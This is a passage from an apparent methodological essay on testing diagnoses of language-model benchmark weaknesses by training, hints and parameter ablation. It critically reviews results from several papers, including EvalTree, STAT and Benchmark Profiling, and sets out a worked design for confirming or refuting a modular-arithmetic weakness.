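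| No differences | 85% throughout | 85% throughout | The original failures have a cause that the experiment left out |

In the third pattern, the model has a small weakness in remainders that long solutions make visible, but it is easy to misread this as a problem with length alone. A model that is 98% accurate per round with remainders and 99.5% accurate with quotients would produce these figures. The gap is about 4 points after three rounds and 16 after 12. In log-odds, though, the gap hardly changes, from 1.4 to 1.5, so a logistic regression would show a clear effect of the concept and almost no interaction with length.

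Finding no differences would not rule out every weakness in number theory. The model's failures on the benchmark may involve inverses or long passages, or the answer key may be wrong. The next experiment should vary one of these.

We can also use the experiment to estimate how much of the benchmark's gap a cause explains. In the second pattern, a long solution lowers the score by 35 points in either version. If long solutions are 60 percentage points more common in number theory than in other topics, as in the invented benchmark, we would expect length alone to produce a gap of 0.6 × 35 = 21 points. If the observed gap were 24 points, other causes would account for the remaining 3. This estimate assumes that a long competition problem lowers the model's score as much as 12 rounds of multiplying and dividing do. We could check this by testing the model on real problems with the same number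 of steps.

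## Testing a diagnosis by training, hinting or disabling parts of the model

A crossed experiment varies the items and leaves the model alone. We can also leave the items alone and change the model. If a model fails number theory items because it has a poor command of modular arithmetic, improving that command should help more on those items than on items about other topics with the same length, wording and auxiliary skills. The quantity to measure is

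$$\text{slice-specific change} = \Delta_{\text{slice}} - \Delta_{\text{matched}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the solve rate after the intervention minus the solve rate before it. The subtraction removes any improvement that helps the model everywhere, such as learning to put its final answer in the right format.

Researchers can change a model's command of a concept by training the model, putting a hint in the prompt, or disabling some of the model's parameters (the learned numbers that make up the network).

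### Training on the listed weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree to find weaknesses in Llama 3.1 8B's MATH results, then trained the model on questions that targeted them. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new questions with solutions for nine weaknesses, and another 128 from a prompt that asked only for general mathematical reasoning. On 1,000 held-out MATH problems, training on the targeted questions raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on the generic ones. It also raised accuracy more than training on questions based on the weaknesses that TextDiff and QualEval reported.

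This is good evidence that the profile is useful to a developer limited to 128 questions, but it doesn't show that missing concepts caused the failures. GPT-4o mini saw five items from the weak slice each time it wrote a question, so the new questions probably resembled those items in length, phrasing and auxiliary skills too. The set also had only about 14 questions per weakness, which is very little for teaching a topic but may be enough to teach a model how to set out a certain kind of solution. Zeng and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether the gains came from the nine weak slices.

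The form of the training data can greatly affect a model's benchmark score. In a case study from *AutoTrainess* (2026), an AI agent prepared data to train Qwen3-4B for the writing benchmark ArenaHard. When given instructions on how to prepare data, the agent produced examples close to the benchmark in format and style. Without the instructions, it tried broader writing data, and the model's score levelled off much lower.

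### Gains slice by slice

*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) controlled for format much better. In its method, STAT, GPT-4o mini reads a small model's poor solutions and lists the skills they lack. One version of STAT then selects MATH training problems that need those skills. The comparison sets each had 9,500 examples from the same pool of problems and rewritten solutions. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

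| Training data | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 44.0% |
| The whole pool | 45.2% |
| The hardest problems | 45.6% |
| Problems with text similar to the difficult ones | 46.0% |
| Problems that need the missing skills | 51.5% |

Since every set drew on the same pool, neither the benchmark's format nor extra training can explain STAT's lead. Harder problems alone did little.

The set of similar problems is the most informative control, because it shows what happens when the training data follows the topic of a failure instead of the missing skill. In one item, a circle passes through the foci of the ellipse $kx^2 + y^2 = 1$ and touches it at two points. The model correctly reached

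$$\frac{\sqrt{k-1}}{\sqrt{k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

which gives $k = 2$, but it then made an algebra mistake and concluded that $k$ could be anything. The similarity method responded with another question about ellipses. GPT-4o mini named equation solving as the missing skill, and STAT produced an equation to solve.

He et al. also measured how much Llama 3.2 1B improved on its ten most frequently missing skills. STAT raised accuracy by more than 10 points on five of them. On modular arithmetic, training on some of the comparison sets made the model worse.

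But STAT targeted all ten skills at once, so none of the ten slices can serve as a control. The 3B model also improved on GSM8K, from 73.0% to 80.2%. Better basic algebra would help there too, so the gain could equally come from repairing the missing skills or from a general improvement. To test whether a model is weak in modular arithmetic, we would have to train it on that skill alone and compare the gain on its slice with the gains on the others.

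The skill labels can also be wrong. *AdaptMI* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, includes an example of this kind of labelling. A model had to add up products of inverses modulo a prime, and at one step it replaced the inverse of $a+1$ with $a+1$ itself. GPT-4o mini correctly marked the solution wrong, but it blamed a claim the model had not made. It then listed modular arithmetic, number theory and fractions as the missing skills, which is a very broad diagnosis for one bad substitution.

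Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer to the comparison we need in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They trained copies of two models on either mathematics or science, then tested them on 1,260 difficult science questions, grouped by whether the question contained numbers to calculate with.

| Model | Training | With numbers (1,172 items) | Without numbers (88 items) |
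|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Science | 15.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 17.2% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Science | 14.2% | 15.9% |

Mathematics training raised Llama's score by 5.7 points on the items with numbers but did not raise it on the items without numbers. Science training helped Qwen far more on the items without numbers. Both training sets consisted of long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, so learning to reason at length can't easily explain why they improved scores on different items. The evidence is limited because there are few items without numbers. Qwen's 11-point gain on them amounts to ten items, with a margin of error of about ±11 points, and Llama's gain from science training amounts to two items.

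### Hints about the concept

A hint, such as a definition, a theorem or a worked example, takes less work than training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For an item that needs the inverse of 5 modulo 17, the hint might be that the inverse of $a$ modulo $n$ is a number $b$ for which $ab$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $n$. The control would be a hint of the same length about something else, such as how to find a median. If the concept is the weak point, the hint about inverses should help more than the control on items in the slice. Neither hint should make much difference on matched geometry items, which don't involve remainders.

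He et al. ran this kind of experiment with worked examples. Before each MATH problem, they gave Qwen2.5 1.5B five examples, using either a fixed set, a random set, or a set that demonstrated the skills the problem needed. These are the model's scores on the problems it had handled badly with the fixed set.

| Topic | Fixed examples | Random examples | Examples of the needed skills |
|---|---|---|---|
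| Algebra | 44.8% | 53.9% | 55.1% |
| Prealgebra | 35.1% | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| Geometry | 21.3% | 23.2% | 28.4% |
| Precalculus | 23.7% | 25.3% | 28.9% |

In algebra, examples of the needed skills raised the score by 10.3 points over a fixed set of examples, but random examples raised it by 9.1, so at most 1.2 points can be due to the skills. In geometry, 5.2 points of the 7.1-point gain depended on showing the right skills.

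Random examples probably helped because the model had done badly on these problems with the fixed examples, and any new prompt recovers some failures. On the problems it had handled well, examples of the needed skills lowered the algebra score from 94.6% to 85.9%, while random examples lowered it only to 92.1%. Across all of MATH, the three kinds of examples gave nearly the same score, between 52.8% and 53.3%. A hint experiment should therefore include problems that the model already solves.

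Qwen2.5 7B scored about the same with written advice from GPT-4o mini (74.4%) as with the fixed examples (74.7%). However, the paper's sample advice is about the triangle inequality, while its sample problem is about a tangent to a semicircle inside a square. Unless the paper paired the wrong samples, some of the advice was useless.

Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 answer science questions, extracted general facts from its reasoning, and gave these to smaller models as hints along with the question. As a control, they gave each smaller model facts from its own reasoning. On GPQA, Qwen2.5 7B scored 35.3% alone, 34.2% with its own facts and 47.2% with DeepSeek-R1's. Llama 3.1 8B scored 28.1%, 29.1% and 43.6% in the same three conditions. Since the models' own facts barely changed their scores, the content of DeepSeek-R1's facts must have mattered, not just the extra text.

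Some of that content may have nearly given away the answer. One question asks which of four structures a gene therapy does not involve, and R-loops are one of the options. DeepSeek-R1's facts include the statement that R-loops are "not directly involved" in the process the therapy relies on. Li and colleagues checked the facts from 300 samples of reasoning and found none that gave away the answer, but a hint like this does more than supply background knowledge. Writing the hints for a concept before seeing the items would be safer.

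A successful hint also doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge. Li and colleagues extracted facts from the reasoning of a mathematics-trained Qwen, then quizzed both that model and the original on them. For the facts used on MMLU-Pro, the original model answered 82.5% of the questions correctly and the trained one 81.5%. Yet giving those facts to the original model raised its MMLU-Pro score to 63.7%, compared with 59.0% when it received its own facts. The original model seems to have had most of this knowledge but failed to recall it when needed. If a definition of modular inverses helps a model, we should also ask it to state the definition unaided.

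The control hint can also lower accuracy. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), adding one or two commonly used theorems to the prompt tended to reduce the accuracy of o3-mini and Grok 3 mini on 40 problems. In one case, o3-mini abandoned a sound approach to apply an irrelevant theorem from the prompt. If the control hint does harm, a concept hint with no effect will look helpful by comparison, so the experiment also needs a version with no hint.

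A hint should also leave out intermediate results, because they let the model skip steps. In *H²R* (2026), supplying the answer to one earlier sub-question raised accuracy on the last one by an average of 5.5 points, or 8.0 points when the answered sub-question was closer to the end.

Withdrawing one piece of help at a time can show which step a model fails at. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), models had to use the record of an investigation to decide between two possible causes. When the prompt stated what to expect under each cause, accuracy was between 88% and 100%. When the models had to work this out themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The record contained the decisive result both times, so the models could interpret that result but often failed to work out what each cause implied.

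### Disabling parameters

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and tried to remove abilities from a model. They defined ten abilities, including quantitative reasoning, deductive reasoning and recall of long-term knowledge, and had o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten people labelled a sample of the questions and chose the intended ability 92% of the time.

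The next step was to find the parameters that matter most for each ability. The importance of parameter $\theta_j$ for ability $a$ is

$$I_j^a \approx \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|$$

where $L$ measures the model's error on the questions for that ability. The derivative shows how fast the error changes as the parameter changes, so the product estimates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero. For each ability, Kim and colleagues set the top 1.024% of parameters to zero, a procedure called *ablation*. They restricted this to the network's MLP layers, which process each token separately.

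They then ran the original and ablated models on ten benchmarks and calculated an Ability Impact Score:

$$\text{AIS} = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{score after ablation}}{\text{original score} - \text{score by guessing}}$$

If a model falls from 85% to 79% on a test where guessing scores 25%, it has lost 6 of its 60 percentage points above guessing, so the AIS is 0.10. This table gives some of the scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

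| Disabled ability | GSM8K (word problems) | LogiQA (logic) | CommonsenseQA | Natural Questions (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.036 | 0.086 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| Inductive reasoning | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.019 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.094 |

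Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks draw on several abilities, and that benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different mixtures of them. Disabling inductive reasoning did the most damage on CommonsenseQA and the least on Natural Questions, though both count as tests of knowledge. On GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, disabling long-term knowledge did more damage than disabling quantitative reasoning.

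These conclusions depend on each ablation mainly damaging the ability it targets, which may not be true. Disabling quantitative reasoning lowered the score proportionally more on Natural Questions than on GSM8K, although factual questions rarely need arithmetic, so the ablation probably damaged something more general. All ten sets of questions are multiple-choice and come from the same model, so parameters that help with reading and answering such questions could rank highly for several abilities.

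Kim and colleagues do not report two controls that would help settle this: disabling the same number of randomly chosen MLP parameters, and testing each ablated model on all ten sets of questions. If the method is selective, disabling quantitative reasoning should reduce performance most on the quantitative questions.

Kim and colleagues tested a more drastic ablation that included the attention layers. It reduced the GSM8K score from 77.3% to about 10% and made the model repeat strings of numbers. Limiting the ablation to MLP layers kept the text fluent, but fluent text doesn't show that the damage was selective. In one sample problem, someone at work walks for five minutes every hour, eight hours a day, for five days. The original model gave the correct total of 200 minutes. The ablated model set the problem up wrongly, multiplied correctly and answered 12,000.

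The small differences between scores are also unreliable. Elsewhere in the paper, disabling quantitative reasoning lowers the GSM8K score from 77.3% to 74.2%, which would make the AIS 0.040 instead of 0.060. Kim and colleagues cite the similarity between three models' profiles, which averages 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, as a sign of robustness. But by their formula, two profiles of ten random numbers would typically score above 0.8.

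Even a perfectly selective ablation would show only that a slice depends on a concept, not that the model fails there because it is weak on the concept. If the model is very weak on the concept, there is little for ablation to remove, and the score may barely change. Ablation is therefore more useful for checking whether a slice tests the concept it is labeled with, preferably on a model that does well on the slice, while training is the better test of a weakness.

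### Results that would confirm or refute the diagnosis

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of number theory problems with long solutions, and 60% of a set of geometry problems that have equally long solutions and require the same auxiliary skills. The equal starting scores matter because a model that already solved 95% of the geometry problems would have little room to improve. We train one copy of the model on short problems in modular arithmetic and another on long problems in probability, with the same number of examples in the same format. We also ask the first copy short, direct questions on modular arithmetic to check that it has learned the concept. All the test problems are new to the model.

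| | Direct questions | Number theory slice | Matched geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **If the concept is the weak point** | | | |
| After training on modular arithmetic | 90% | 78% | 63% |
| After training on long solutions | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| **If length is the weak point** | | | |
| After training on modular arithmetic | 90% | 62% | 61% |
| After training on long solutions | 61% | 76% | 75% |

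In the first case, training on modular arithmetic raises accuracy on the slice by 18 points and on the matched items by 3, a slice-specific change of 15 points. Training on long solutions helps both groups slightly and equally. These results would confirm a weakness in modular arithmetic. With 200 items in each group, the 15-point change has a margin of error of about ±13 points, so each group should have at least 200 items. The experiment also needs several training runs, since results can vary between runs.

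If accuracy on the direct questions had stayed at 60%, the training would have failed to teach the concept, and the other results would not test the diagnosis. In the second case, the model does learn modular arithmetic, but its score on the slice rises by only one point more than its score on the matched items. Training on long solutions that contain no number theory then raises both groups' scores by about 15 points. Together, these results would refute the diagnosis, provided the groups are large enough to rule out a sizeable slice-specific change. With 800 items in each group, the margin of error on the difference between their gains would be about ±7 points.
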